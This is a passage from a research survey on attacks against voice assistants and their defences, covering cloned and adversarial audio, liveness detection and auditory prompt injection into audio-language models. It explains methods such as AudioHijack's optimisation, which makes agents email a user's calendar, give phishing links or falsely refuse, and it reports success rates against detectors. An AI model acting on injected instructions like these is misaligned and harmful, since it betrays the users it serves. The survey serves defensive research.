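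FakeBob also worked through the air. In a test against one open system, all the recordings passed at one metre, 40% at four metres and 10% at eight. On Azure, 70% passed, but the team tried only recordings that Azure had already accepted as files. Since it had accepted 26% as files, about 18% of the original set would have passed through the air.

The altered recordings needed a much louder perturbation to work through a loudspeaker. In a listening study, 84.8% of responses described these recordings as noisy, compared with 10.7% for normal speech. The added noise had less effect on whose voice people heard. When listeners compared one of these recordings with normal speech by the same person, 54.0% said the speakers were different, but 42.2% also said this about two unaltered recordings of one person.

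The team also tried four defences from speech recognition, including quantisation and Yang's comparison of part of a recording with the whole, but they had little effect. Yang's method relies on changes in the transcript, and FakeBob can work without changing the words.

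## Telling a live speaker from a loudspeaker or a synthesiser

Cloned voices, replayed recordings and adversarial examples usually reach an assistant through a loudspeaker. A detector that recognises loudspeakers could therefore stop them all without knowing how the attacker made the sound. Xu, Wu and colleagues observe that most defences address only one kind of attack, and present liveness detection as a way to protect the whole system.

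Liveness detectors rely on physical differences between a mouth and a loudspeaker. Other detectors rely on traces that a synthesiser leaves in the speech. An assistant may need both kinds, because a replayed recording of the owner contains no synthetic speech, and a cloned voice that an attacker feeds straight into a phone call never passes through a loudspeaker.

### The frequency response of a loudspeaker

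Small loudspeakers reproduce the low frequencies of a voice badly and often exaggerate the higher ones. Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *Void*, used this to detect replayed speech with a single ordinary microphone. In one of their examples, about 70% of the power in a live voice lay below 1 kHz, but when a phone played a voice, it took all the frequencies up to about 4 kHz to account for the same share.

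Better loudspeakers don't spread the power in this way, but their output has fewer sharp peaks at low frequencies than a live voice. Void measures both effects and adds coefficients from linear prediction, the method that WaveGuard used to rebuild speech. A classifier uses the resulting 97 numbers to label each command as live or replayed in about 0.035 seconds. Engineers at a large company had told the team that they would normally reject any check that added a tenth of a second or had an equal error rate much above 10%.

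The team recorded 120 people and replayed their commands through 15 kinds of loudspeaker. Void's equal error rate on these recordings was 0.3%. In further tests, the same classifier caught 99.7% of garbled commands, all 311 ultrasonic commands, and 90.2% of synthetic commands played through four loudspeakers.

Void's equal error rate was 11.6% on a public collection of replayed speech from 2017, compared with 0.3% on the team's own recordings. The team split its recordings at random, so the same people and loudspeakers appeared in both the training and test data. The public test used new people and included professional studio equipment. Void missed almost one in five replays from one studio loudspeaker. In another test, the researchers trained it on 20 men and one loudspeaker and tested it on 20 women and two other loudspeakers, and its accuracy fell to 82.1%.

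### Breath and mouth movements

When someone says "p" or "b" close to a microphone, a puff of breath strikes it and produces a low thump called pop noise. A loudspeaker moves air back and forth but doesn't blow it at the microphone. Meng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, list pop noise among the cues that earlier detectors used. The puff soon disperses, so the user has to speak very close to the microphone. An attacker who records the user at close range may also capture the pops in the recording.

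VoiceGesture, a 2017 system for phones, senses the mouth by reflected sound. The phone plays a very high tone while the user speaks, and records the echo from the moving lips and jaw. If part of the mouth moves towards the phone at speed $v$, the frequency $f$ of the echo rises by about

$$\Delta f = \frac{2vf}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound. For a 20 kHz tone and lips that move at 10 centimetres a second, the rise is about 12 Hz. Speech produces a changing pattern of such shifts, which a vibrating loudspeaker cone does not reproduce. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the user must speak near the phone, whereas Void also works from a few metres away.

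VoiceLive uses a phone's two microphones instead. Different speech sounds form at different places in the mouth and throat, so the delay between the two microphones changes slightly from sound to sound. A loudspeaker produces them all in the same place.

### The sound field around a smart speaker

A smart speaker can compare more microphones without asking the user to hold anything. Meng and colleagues built ArrayID for devices with microphones in a ring. If $y_k$ is the strength of one frequency at microphone $k$, and there are $N$ microphones, they define the array fingerprint at that frequency as

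$$F = \mathrm{std}\bigl(\log y_1, \log y_2, \dots, \log y_N\bigr)$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. Suppose four microphones measure strengths of 4, 5, 6 and 5. If the user speaks twice as loudly, the strengths become 8, 10, 12 and 10. Doubling adds the same amount to every logarithm, so the fingerprint stays the same. The ring also keeps the spread of distances to the microphones nearly constant as the user moves around.

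Meng and colleagues model the sound source as a single point. On that assumption alone, a mouth and a loudspeaker in the same place would produce the same fingerprint, because the original sound cancels out of the formula. They attribute the difference they measured to neither source being a point. A face and a loudspeaker send sound out in different patterns, which the microphones sample from several sides.

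ArrayID combines the fingerprint with other features of the sound. The team tested it on two development boards, with 20 people and 14 playback devices, and it classified 99.84% of the recordings correctly. Accuracy was still 98.2% when people walked as they spoke and 99.3% in a different room. On ReMASC, an independent collection with recordings from outdoors and vehicles as well as indoors, ArrayID scored 97.78%. Void scored 98.81% on the team's own recordings but 84.37% on ReMASC. (Void also rejected live speech in a 2023 retest.)

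ArrayID was less accurate for people who were not in its training data. Average accuracy fell to 92.97%, and for one person it was 74.53%. The same features could be used to identify which of the 20 people was speaking with 99.88% accuracy, so the classifier may have learned traits of individual voices as well as general traits of live speech. Users can reduce the problem by supplying samples of their speech. With an average of 51 commands from each person, less than three minutes of speech, accuracy was 99.14%.

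Noise is harder to avoid. When the researchers raised it to 65 decibels, roughly the level of a lively conversation, accuracy dropped to 86.3%.

### Worn devices and magnetic fields

*Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz et al., 2017) describes VAuth, which adds a sensor to glasses, earphones or a necklace. The sensor picks up the vibration of the body's surface when the wearer speaks. The assistant carries out a command only if this vibration matches the speech at its own microphone. An attacker with a perfect clone of the owner's voice would still have to make the sensor vibrate in the same pattern. VAuth also checks the entire command, so an attacker can't wait for the owner to say the wake word and then give a command of their own.

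*WearID* (2020) describes a similar comparison that uses the motion sensor already in many wearables. The sensor can pick up speech through the air, but only within about 25 centimetres of the mouth. This short range helps security because an attacker's loudspeaker would have to be just as close to the wearable.

*MagLive* (2024) uses a phone's magnetic sensor to tell a live speaker from a loudspeaker. Most loudspeakers move their cones with a coil and a magnet, which disturb the magnetic field nearby. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier magnetic method made the user recite a passphrase while moving the phone along a set path. MagLive needs neither this movement nor extra hardware. Magnetic fields weaken quickly with distance, so the method suits a phone near the sound source better than a smart speaker across the room.

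The table shows the main results and what each system requires of the user.

| System | Test | Result | What the user must own or do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Void | 120 people, 15 loudspeakers | 0.3% equal error rate | Nothing extra |
| VoiceLive | 12 people | 1% equal error rate | Speak near a phone with two microphones |
| ArrayID | 20 people, 14 playback devices | 99.84% accuracy | Own a speaker with a microphone ring and supply samples |
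| VAuth | 18 people, 30 commands | Below 0.1% false acceptances | Wear the sensor |
| WearID | Normal conditions | 99.8% accuracy | Keep a wearable near the mouth |
| MagLive | Various settings | 0.77% equal error rate | Use a phone with a magnetic sensor |

These results all come from the systems' own designers, who tested under different conditions, so they can't be used to rank the systems. VAuth's figure also leaves out how often it rejected the owner. Ahmed and colleagues put VAuth's detection rate at about 97%. VAuth provides the most direct evidence that the owner is speaking, but it doesn't work for someone who takes off the glasses at home.

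### Compensating for the loudspeaker

An attacker can edit a recording to compensate for how the loudspeaker changes the sound. If the loudspeaker halves the strength of one frequency range, the attacker doubles that range in the recording, so the spectrum that reaches the microphone resembles live speech. *When the Differences in Frequency Domain are Compensated* (2020) calls this a modulated replay attack and tests it on eight existing detectors with six playback devices. According to Meng and colleagues, the attack can get past single-microphone detectors.

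Ahmed's team had already tried altering the frequency balance by hand, and Void still detected 86 to 89% of those recordings. They thought a close imitation would be difficult because loudspeakers add their own distortions at low frequencies. The modulated attack is more precise because the attacker measures the particular loudspeaker and calculates the correction from those measurements. But it requires access to the playback device and a recording of the victim made with a suitable microphone.

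The 2020 paper also proposes a defence called DualGuard, which looks for either ringing in the waveform or distortion in the spectrum. Ringing is small ripples that continue after an abrupt change in the sound. DualGuard checks for both because a strong correction leaves ringing, while a weaker one causes less ringing but leaves the spectrum distorted. It detected about 98% of modulated replays, but only about 85% when it recorded at 44,100 samples a second. Alexa devices send 16,000 samples a second, which would preserve even less of the fast ripples.

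Several microphones make the correction harder, because an attacker who matches the spectrum at one microphone still leaves the differences between microphones around the ring. Meng and colleagues played modulated recordings through an Amazon Echo, an iPad and a phone, and ArrayID caught 100%, 92.7% and 97.3% of them respectively. They had not designed these recordings to imitate the sound field of a human head, so the test is weak evidence of how well ArrayID would catch recordings that do.

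### Detecting synthetic speech

A synthetic-speech detector is usually a neural network trained on labelled recordings of real and synthetic speech. It may pick up unnatural silences, unusual energy in some frequency range or other fine details that a synthesiser gets wrong. The designer doesn't have to specify these details, but the next generation of synthesisers may get them right.

Since 2015 a series of public challenges called ASVspoof has tested such detectors. The organisers release recordings for training and later test the entries on attacks missing from the training set. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), the 2015 edition covered early statistical synthesis, and the 2021 edition had separate tracks for speech sent over a phone line, replayed speech and deepfakes. The 2017 edition covered replay, and its data served as the public test for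 Void. Entries to that edition had equal error rates from 6.7% to 45.6%.

The fifth ASVspoof challenge is much harder than the earlier ones, which used about 100 speakers recorded in a room without echoes. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) drew on audiobooks that more than 4,000 people had recorded on their own devices. Contributors could test their synthetic voices on sample detectors and adjust them to make them more convincing. The final test contained 16 kinds of attack, none of them in the training data, and seven added an adversarial filter meant to fool the detector or the speaker-verification system. The organisers also compressed many of the recordings, some with a neural codec.

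They ranked detectors by a cost that weighs the two kinds of error differently. They assumed that 5% of recordings were synthetic and that accepting one was ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording. This gives

$$\text{cost} = 1.9\,P_{\text{FR}} + P_{\text{FA}}$$

where $P_{\text{FR}}$ is the share of genuine recordings that the detector rejects and $P_{\text{FA}}$ is the share of synthetic ones that it accepts. A detector that makes each error 5% of the time costs 0.145. One that accepts everything costs 1.

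The main ranking used whichever threshold gave each detector its lowest detection cost. A manufacturer has to set the threshold in advance, which can make a detector perform much worse. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) reports that one team's detector had a cost of 0.66 at the best threshold but 1.00 at the preset one, no better than accepting every recording. The challenge encouraged teams to adjust their scores for the preset threshold but didn't require it, so part of the gap may have been easy to fix.

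That team's equal error rate rose from 18.63% in the challenge's progress phase to 28.41% in the final test. AASIST, a well-known detector that the organisers supplied for comparison, reached 29.12%. Both were trained only on the challenge's training data. Teams in the open category could start from networks already trained on large collections of ordinary speech. In *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025), detectors built on such networks had much lower equal error rates, between 4.2% and 5.2% on the final test.

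### Errors outside the training conditions

Even these detectors did worse on the final test than on the development data. One had an equal error rate of 0.34% in development and 4.75% in the final test. The final test introduced new synthesisers, compression and adversarial filters together, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them. Another version had a higher error rate in development, 1.82%, but a lower one in the final test, 4.17%, so a developer who relied on the development results would have chosen the worse detector.

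If 4.17% of genuine commands were rejected, someone who gave twenty commands a day would have at least one rejected on most days. This is only a rough estimate, because the test used sentences from audiobooks rather than short requests spoken across a kitchen.

In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner sent the same synthetic recordings to detectors as files and over a phone call. Seven detectors accepted 1.9% to 3.2% of the recordings as genuine when they arrived as files, but 8.1% to 13.8% over the phone. The phone line removes high frequencies and compresses the rest, which probably destroys some of the traces of synthesis. An eighth detector, built on a pre-trained network and designed for phone audio, accepted slightly fewer over the phone than as files. Training for a particular kind of distortion can therefore work well if the developer knows which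 kind to expect.

*ASVspoof 5* doesn't cover playback through a loudspeaker. One track covers recordings posted online, and the other covers speech that an attacker inserts into a phone system without playing it aloud. Its error rates may apply to an assistant that accepts files or calls, but they are a poor guide to attacks that play a cloned voice to a smart speaker across a room. Echoes and loudspeaker distortion can hide the synthesiser's traces, but they can also help a liveness detector recognise playback. ReMASC is the nearest equivalent here for recordings made outside the laboratory, and Void's much lower accuracy on it shows how much a change of surroundings can matter.

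According to the 2026 survey, the crowdsourced material in ASVspoof 5 may also contain labelling errors, and the organisers have withheld some details of the attacks. This secrecy makes it harder for teams to tailor their detectors to the test, but it also makes the results harder to reproduce.

### Defeating the detector and the voice check together

Banks and call centres often combine speaker verification with a synthetic-speech detector and ask callers to repeat a random phrase, which a replayed recording can't supply. In 2023 Kassis and Hengartner presented an attack on this combination. The caller's speech had to pass speaker verification and the detector, and a speech recogniser had to confirm that it contained the right phrase. The researchers assumed that the system revealed only whether it had accepted the caller.

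One attack is based on the idea that different detectors rely on many of the same clues, such as silences that are too clean or an unnatural balance of frequencies. A program generates the requested phrase in the victim's voice and then alters it to remove these clues. This takes about four seconds and doesn't require querying the target or optimising the sound against it. The changes are slight enough that the voice usually still passes as the victim's.

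One study tested 14 detectors using 474 synthetic recordings of 48 people. Every detector accepted more of the altered recordings than of the originals. The acceptance rate rose from 1.9% to 11.6% for the strongest detector, which was designed for phone audio, and from 1.9% to 65.8% for the weakest.

The table gives the success rates against complete systems for four of the 70 combinations of detector and voice check. MCG and LCNN are two more detectors. Voice ID is Amazon's service for call centres, not the feature on Alexa devices.

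| Detector and voice check | Unaltered clone, 3 attempts | Unaltered clone, 6 attempts | Altered clone, 3 attempts | Altered clone, 6 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCG, research system | 5.6% | 10.8% | 91.8% | 99.3% |
| AASIST, Resemblyzer | 5.0% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 64.8% |
| Phone-audio detector, Amazon Voice ID | 4.4% | 8.7% | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| LCNN, Amazon Voice ID | 1.9% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 9.6% |

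The 99% in the paper's abstract is the best result after six attempts, and the last row is the worst. (The paper's text names a different combination as the hardest to defeat, with 15.6% after six attempts.) Kassis and Hengartner did not measure repeated attempts directly. They estimated the probability $p$ that one recording would pass, and calculated the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts as

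$$1-(1-p)^n$$

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but some voices may be consistently easier to clone. If an attacker always succeeded against half of all victims and never against the rest, the average success rate would be 50%. The formula would then predict 98% after six attempts, but the real figure would still be 50%. The calculated rates are therefore probably too high for repeated attempts on a single victim, although the single-attempt rates come from actual tests.

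The researchers also took the 474 recordings from a 2019 collection and chose them by ear for quality, as a careful attacker might. Most of the detectors were trained on other parts of the same collection, so newer detectors could do better and newer synthesisers could make the attack stronger. Amazon's service had no synthetic-speech detector at the time, but Amazon added one after the researchers reported their results.

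Over a real phone line, the phone-audio detector accepted 6.0% of the altered recordings, and seven other detectors accepted between 22% and 57%. Kassis said in the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* that voice authentication is still better than no additional security. Hengartner hoped that companies relying on it alone would add other measures. Speech assistants had weaker defences than the banks, and according to the 2023 paper, Siri and Google Assistant used no synthetic-speech detectors.

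### Detecting adversarial examples after playback

FakeBob's recordings pass a voice check without containing a synthetic voice, so a detector of synthetic speech may miss them. A common way to catch them, similar to WaveGuard, is to clean the recording and compare how well it matches the enrolled voice before and after. A large change suggests that an attacker tuned a perturbation to produce the match.

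This works best if the detector and the attacker use the same speaker-verification model. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, object that attackers usually have to build their recordings using a different model, so the change in score may be too small or unpredictable to be useful. Their own detector learns only from genuine speech and flags recordings that don't resemble it, so it doesn't depend on the verification model.

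To test it, the team assembled about 800 hours of adversarial recordings aimed at eight speaker-verification systems. Some were files, and others had been through one of three playback devices and one of three recording devices. The team also strengthened the attack by training a neural network to imitate playback and including it in the optimisation. This raised the success rate after real playback by an average of 17.8 percentage points, and at least a third of the recordings still worked.

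The new detector had an equal error rate of 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison. At that rate, it would still reject about one in nine genuine commands. The attackers in this test had not adapted their recordings to the new detector.

### When a loudspeaker speaks for the user

Even a liveness detector that made no errors would cause an assistant to refuse some legitimate commands. Some people who cannot speak type their words into a device that says them aloud, and may use it to ask an assistant to turn on the lights or unlock the door. A parent on speakerphone may ask the smart speaker in the kitchen to set a timer for a child. In both cases the detector would correctly identify a loudspeaker, but the assistant should still accept the command. VAuth would also reject these commands, because the user's body doesn't vibrate with the words.

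People who expect to lose their speech sometimes record their voice in advance so that a device can later speak in a copy of it. The commands they give through the device are synthetic, come from a loudspeaker and sound like them. An attacker's clone of their voice has the same properties. If a speech assistant accepted the device because of how it sounds, it would also accept anyone who could imitate that sound.

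A live voice does not prove that the speaker has permission to give a command. A stranger who shouts "open the garage" through a window would pass a liveness test.

Ahmed and colleagues make a good case for using liveness detection to prevent accidental activation, which is a separate problem from attacks. An assistant that ignored speech from televisions and music players would wake by mistake less often and do less unnecessary transcription. For suspicious commands, they recommend asking for further proof, such as a spoken password, instead of refusing outright. This would allow a person with a speech aid to continue, but it would also admit an attacker who had recorded the password earlier.

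## Hidden instructions to assistants built on audio-language models

A liveness detector does not help when the owner wants the assistant to listen to a recording. People ask assistants to summarise meetings, transcribe voice messages and identify songs, and an audio-language model processes that sound in the same network as the user's request. The network does not firmly separate audio to analyse from instructions to follow, so whoever supplies the recording can try to insert instructions of their own, an attack called auditory prompt injection.

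### The user as victim

Most research on attacking audio-language models is about jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Sirens' Whisper, for example, delivered jailbreak prompts by near-ultrasound. In a typical jailbreak, the attacker is the user, controls the whole input and doesn't need to hide the attack. In prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker controls only the recording, doesn't know what the user will ask about it, and must keep the user from noticing anything wrong.

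Defences against jailbreaks don't carry over easily to hidden instructions. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes several defences that push a model's internal calculations towards refusing harmful requests. But Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARGUS* that an injected instruction is often harmless in itself. For example, "Email my calendar to this address" is a normal request if it comes from the owner.

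### The first injections through sound

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues attacked PandaGPT, an open chatbot that accepts sound. They first tried adding a spoken instruction to a recording, but PandaGPT did not follow it. Making the recording's internal representation match that of a written instruction also seemed unpromising, partly because PandaGPT compresses a whole recording into a vector the size of a single word token.

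They succeeded by controlling the chatbot's answer instead. Their program altered a recording until PandaGPT, when asked to describe it, gave an answer the attacker had chosen, such as a phishing message or a promise to follow some instruction from then on. Because a chatbot processes the earlier conversation again before each new answer, the promise influenced its later answers. One altered recording made PandaGPT keep mentioning Italy.

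These were proofs of concept, with no reported success rates. The attackers needed full access to the model and put no limit on how loud the perturbation could be. The user could also read the planted promise in the chatbot's first answer.

### How AudioHijack works

In May 2026 Chen and colleagues presented a much more thorough attack, AudioHijack, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The attacker again knows the model's internals but can change only the recording, which could be a song the user uploads, the attacker's own speech in an online meeting, or a clip an assistant fetches from the web.

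AudioHijack also makes the model start its answer with words the attacker chose. If those words are a promise to list the next three days' calendar events and email them to a certain address, the model tends to continue by calling its calendar and email tools.

To find the altered recording $\hat{x}$, the program minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[\ell(M(\hat{x},c),\,r)\bigr] + \alpha\,\|\hat{x}-x*h_0\| + \beta\,\max\{\kappa-W,\,0\}$$

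The first term is the penalty when the model $M$ gives a low probability to the attacker's response $r$, averaged over many possible user requests $c$. Chen and colleagues used 100 requests for training and another 100 for testing. When they optimised a recording for only one request, it succeeded between 18% and 65% of the time on other requests, depending on the behaviour they wanted. Training on many requests raised the success rate to more than 77%.

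The second term keeps the result close to $x*h_0$, the original recording with the echoes of a real room. The program divides the recording into pieces about 0.2 seconds long, gives each its own pattern of echoes, and adjusts those patterns to carry the attack. Because it doesn't add a separate noise, a listener may mistake the change for the sound of the room.

The third term penalises low attention to the recording. As a language model produces each word, it assigns weights to the earlier parts of its input, and these determine how much each part contributes. $W$ is the average weight on the recording. If $W$ falls below a floor $\kappa$, the penalty pushes it back up, so that the recording has more influence relative to the user's request.

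In models that turn sound into audio tokens, the conversion blocks gradient descent, much as rounding does. AudioHijack gets around this by running the model with the chosen token but computing the gradient as if the model had used a weighted mixture of tokens.

Chen and colleagues based their claim that the result is imperceptible on software measurements, without a listening test. The signal-to-noise ratio was at least 28.6 decibels on average for speech, music and other sounds, so the remaining difference had about a seven-hundredth of the recording's power. They calculated this against the recording with echoes already added, so the figure excludes the echoes, which are the most noticeable change. A user who has never heard the original may well accept the echo, but confirming that would require a listening test.

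### Results on open models and commercial agents

The team tested 13 open models on requests that were not used to train the attack, and reported average success rates of 79% to 96%. The lowest and highest averages both came from attempts to misuse tools, which only three of the models supported. For five other kinds of misbehaviour, such as refusing a request or giving a phishing link, the averages across all 13 models ranged from 84% to 94%.

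SpeechGPT was the exception, with success rates of 15% to 42%. It has only 1,000 audio tokens, while two similar models have more than 16,300, so the attacker has fewer ways to influence it. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before emailing the calendar, and that attack worked 59% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% on the other two models with tools.

The attack needs about ten seconds of sound to work well, and it is less effective in a long recording. When the team altered 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, one small model falsely claimed in 97% of trials that it couldn't hear the audio. In a ten-minute clip the rate fell to 58%, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%.

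The team then sent recordings built on open models to three commercial voice agents. The table shows how often each agent misbehaved as intended.

| Behaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
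| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

In one kind of tool misuse, the agent downloaded a file from an address chosen by the attacker while the user was asking about something else.

These rates are for recordings that had already worked on an open model, so an untested recording would succeed somewhat less often. The first two agents are also closely related to the open models used to build the attack. Voxtral Small shares its audio encoder with Voxtral Mini but has a different, larger language model, and the attack was less successful on it in almost every category. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transfer is still weak, especially between model families. They did not test complete products such as phones or smart speakers, where other software might block an action or give the attacker more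 to exploit.

They reported the problem to both companies before publication. According to CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, Microsoft responded that the work improved understanding of model resilience and that developers could add safeguards in their own applications. Mistral did not respond before the article appeared.

### Defences that examine the prompt, the answer or the audio

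Chen and colleagues tried several defences against AudioHijack. They first added a warning to the model's prompt, with one example of a normal exchange and one of an injection. For most behaviours, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points, even though the attacker had not prepared for the warning.

Asking the model to check whether its own answer matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. The check worked best on openly malicious answers. It almost never caught false refusals or false claims of hearing nothing, because an assistant might normally say "I can't help with that."

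Like WaveGuard, a third defence relies on attacks being fragile. It hides some of the audio tokens and measures how much the model's word probabilities change. The researchers rated this detector by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms at every threshold. Yang's team used the same measure, which is the chance that a random attack gets a higher suspicion score than a random normal recording. If three attacks score 9, 6 and 4, and three normal recordings score 7, 3 and 2, the attack scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5.

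Hiding tokens gave an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85, depending on how many the defence hid. The equal error rate was between 21% and 36%, so at that setting even the best version would reject about one normal recording in five.

WaveGuard's audio transformations did worse, with AUCs below 0.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transformations leave the echo-like perturbation largely intact. However, the test doesn't quite settle how WaveGuard would perform. WaveGuard normally compares transcripts, but these models answer questions about the audio, so the team compared word probabilities, which they found unstable. They also left out mel inversion, the transformation that held up best in WaveGuard's own tests.

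### Detecting the attack inside the model

The most successful detector used the model's attention weights. For each answer, it subtracted the weights on the user's request from the weights on the recording, across all the layers of the network. A simple classifier then used these differences to separate attacks from normal use. It caught 93% of attacks (recall), and 98% of its alarms were correct (precision).

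This detector has an advantage because the attack cannot work without changing the model's attention. An echo in the recording is unremarkable, and the answer may be an ordinary sentence, but the recording must outweigh the user's request. Attention to the recording rose during optimisation even when the team left out the term that rewards it, so the rise is not simply a product of that term.

An attacker who knows about the detector can make the trace fainter. When the researchers lowered the attention floor $\kappa$ from 0.015 to 0.01, the detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate dropped by at most ten percentage points. This adaptation was mild, and an attacker could also include the detector in the optimisation, as other researchers did with defences for speech recognition.

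Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If the test used equal numbers of attacks and normal recordings, the original detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the normal ones. At that rate, with one attack in a thousand recordings, it would raise about 20 false alarms for each attack it caught.

Application developers who use the model over the internet usually can't see its attention weights, so the detector is mainly an option for the company that runs the model, not one of the application safeguards that Microsoft mentioned.

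*ARGUS* offers further evidence that a model's internal state can reveal an injection. Lu and colleagues inserted synthetic speech with a competing instruction into recordings, then trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Kimi-Audio, an open model. In most layers, the classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether the model was following the user or the attacker. But the researchers measured the activations after supplying the corresponding answer, so the classifiers may partly have recognised the answers. In a more convincing test, the team shifted the activations in the direction the classifiers had found, and the model followed the user more often. Shifting them the other way had the opposite effect.

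### Training a model to ignore injected speech

Instructions in plain speech are easier for a user to notice than AudioHijack's, and models don't always follow them. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes turning untrusted text into speech as a defence. Attacks in written text succeeded 27.3% of the time on GPT-Audio-Mini and 50.5% on Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. When the models received the same text as speech, the rates fell to 1.3% and 15.8%.

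Blocking the instruction doesn't guarantee that the user gets a correct answer, as Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, show. Their defence, ERASE, begins with a recording that contains an injected spoken instruction and makes a copy in which silence replaces that instruction. The original model hears the copy, while a version in training hears the attack. For each next word $w$, training reduces the difference between their probabilities $P$ and $Q$:

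$$\sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

If the original model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" 0.2, while the version in training gives each 0.5, the sum is 0.19. It is zero when both models give the same probabilities. The trained model therefore learns to answer as if the instruction had been silence, and it no longer needs the silenced copy after training.

The table compares ERASE with other defences on a small open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, answering questions about recordings. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD also retrain the model.

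| Defence | Followed the attacker at least partly | Correct answers, under attack | Correct answers, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.4% | 25.9% | 60.6% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 33.1% | 59.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| SecOPD | 0% | 58.5% | 59.4% |
| ERASE | 0% | 60.1% | 61.2% |

Without a defence, the injected speech spoiled far more answers than it hijacked. ARGUS stopped the hijacking but did not prevent most of the spoiled answers. Its audio version also rejected 96% of the model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems that contained no attack. Under attack, a larger model answered 64.2% of questions correctly with SecOPD, slightly more than the 63.4% with ERASE.

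Hong and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat ERASE. In their tests, the injected speech occupied a separate stretch of the recording, which made it easy to replace with silence. AudioHijack changes the sound the user wants the model to analyse, so silencing the altered part would remove that sound too.

### Talking over the user

An attacker can also speak at the same time as the user, without access to the model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, mixed commands into users' requests in ten ways, including garbled speech, ultrasonic methods and foreign languages. They boosted the commands to survive the overlap and began them with phrases such as "Task updated, execute now". They tested 11 models in a simulated environment with more than 50 tools, and used another language model to help judge whether each had followed the attacker's commands.

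A preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable, following 69.1% of the injected commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed 27.0%, but it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its apparent resistance may reflect weaker understanding. Commands in a foreign language succeeded 72.4% of the time across all the models, although the speech had no hidden perturbation for a detector to find.

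The team also attacked a Doubao AI smartphone while 20 volunteers talked to it. Inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. In one demonstration, the phone shared the user's live location by text message.

To stop these attacks, Liu and colleagues built CADV, which separates overlapping voices and transcribes the weaker one. It blocks the request if the voices belong to different people and the weaker one's words seem meaningful. CADV lowered the average success rate of ultrasonic DolphinAttack commands from 81.6% to 34.0%, and of foreign-language commands from 72.4% to 29.0%.

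CADV raised false alarms on at most 1.5% of normal requests with background noise from a station, a street, a bus or a park. The rate was 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting, because a colleague talking nearby is also a second voice saying something meaningful. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases. They also warn that CADV is less reliable if the attacker replays or clones the user's own voice, because it relies on the two voices being different.

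## Why checks on the signal fall short: the argument examined

CADV can often tell that two people are speaking, but the sound doesn't reveal which of them has the right to give orders. Most signal-level defences have some gap of this kind. That doesn't prove such defences must fail, since it could also mean that nobody has built a good one yet. The general case against them has five premises:

1. The right to give a command is not a property of the waveform.
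2. Machines and people hear differently, and closing the gap makes recognition less accurate.
3. An attacker who knows about a check can design a sound that passes it.
4. Rooms, devices and voices vary, so a check needs a loose threshold.
5. Detectors learn from past attacks, so they tend to miss new ones.

If all five premises hold, an assistant shouldn't carry out a risky command just because the sound passed a check. But each premise may matter a great deal for one kind of attack and hardly at all for another.

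### The right to give a command

A recording of "unlock the front door" may show that a child is speaking, and even which child, but it can't show whether the parents allow the child to unlock the door. They may allow it at four in the afternoon but not at midnight, and the voice and words would be the same at both times.

Instructions hidden in a recording raise the same problem. Chen and colleagues point out that a hijacked model's answer can comply with safety policies and still harm the user.

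A voice could serve as evidence of authority, as a door key does, but it is weaker evidence because it is easy to record and its owner can't replace it after a theft. People trust keys, which have no authority of their own either, because the right people usually have them.

A better reply is that some signals have no legitimate use. Nobody needs to address a kitchen speaker by laser or in 25 kHz ultrasound, so a check can reject such signals without establishing who is authorised to do what. The argument's premise is true of every command, but a check fails for that reason only when an attack can sound like an authorised request. Replayed voices, cloned voices and instructions in a recording can all do so.

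### The gap between human and machine hearing

Some ways of closing the gap do reduce accuracy. Dompteur's recommended setting caused about one extra mistake in every 55 words. In the Occam team's tests, adversarial training made their attack examples less successful but also worsened recognition of clean speech. It took more than ten times as long as ordinary training, according to *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* by Wang and colleagues (2023).

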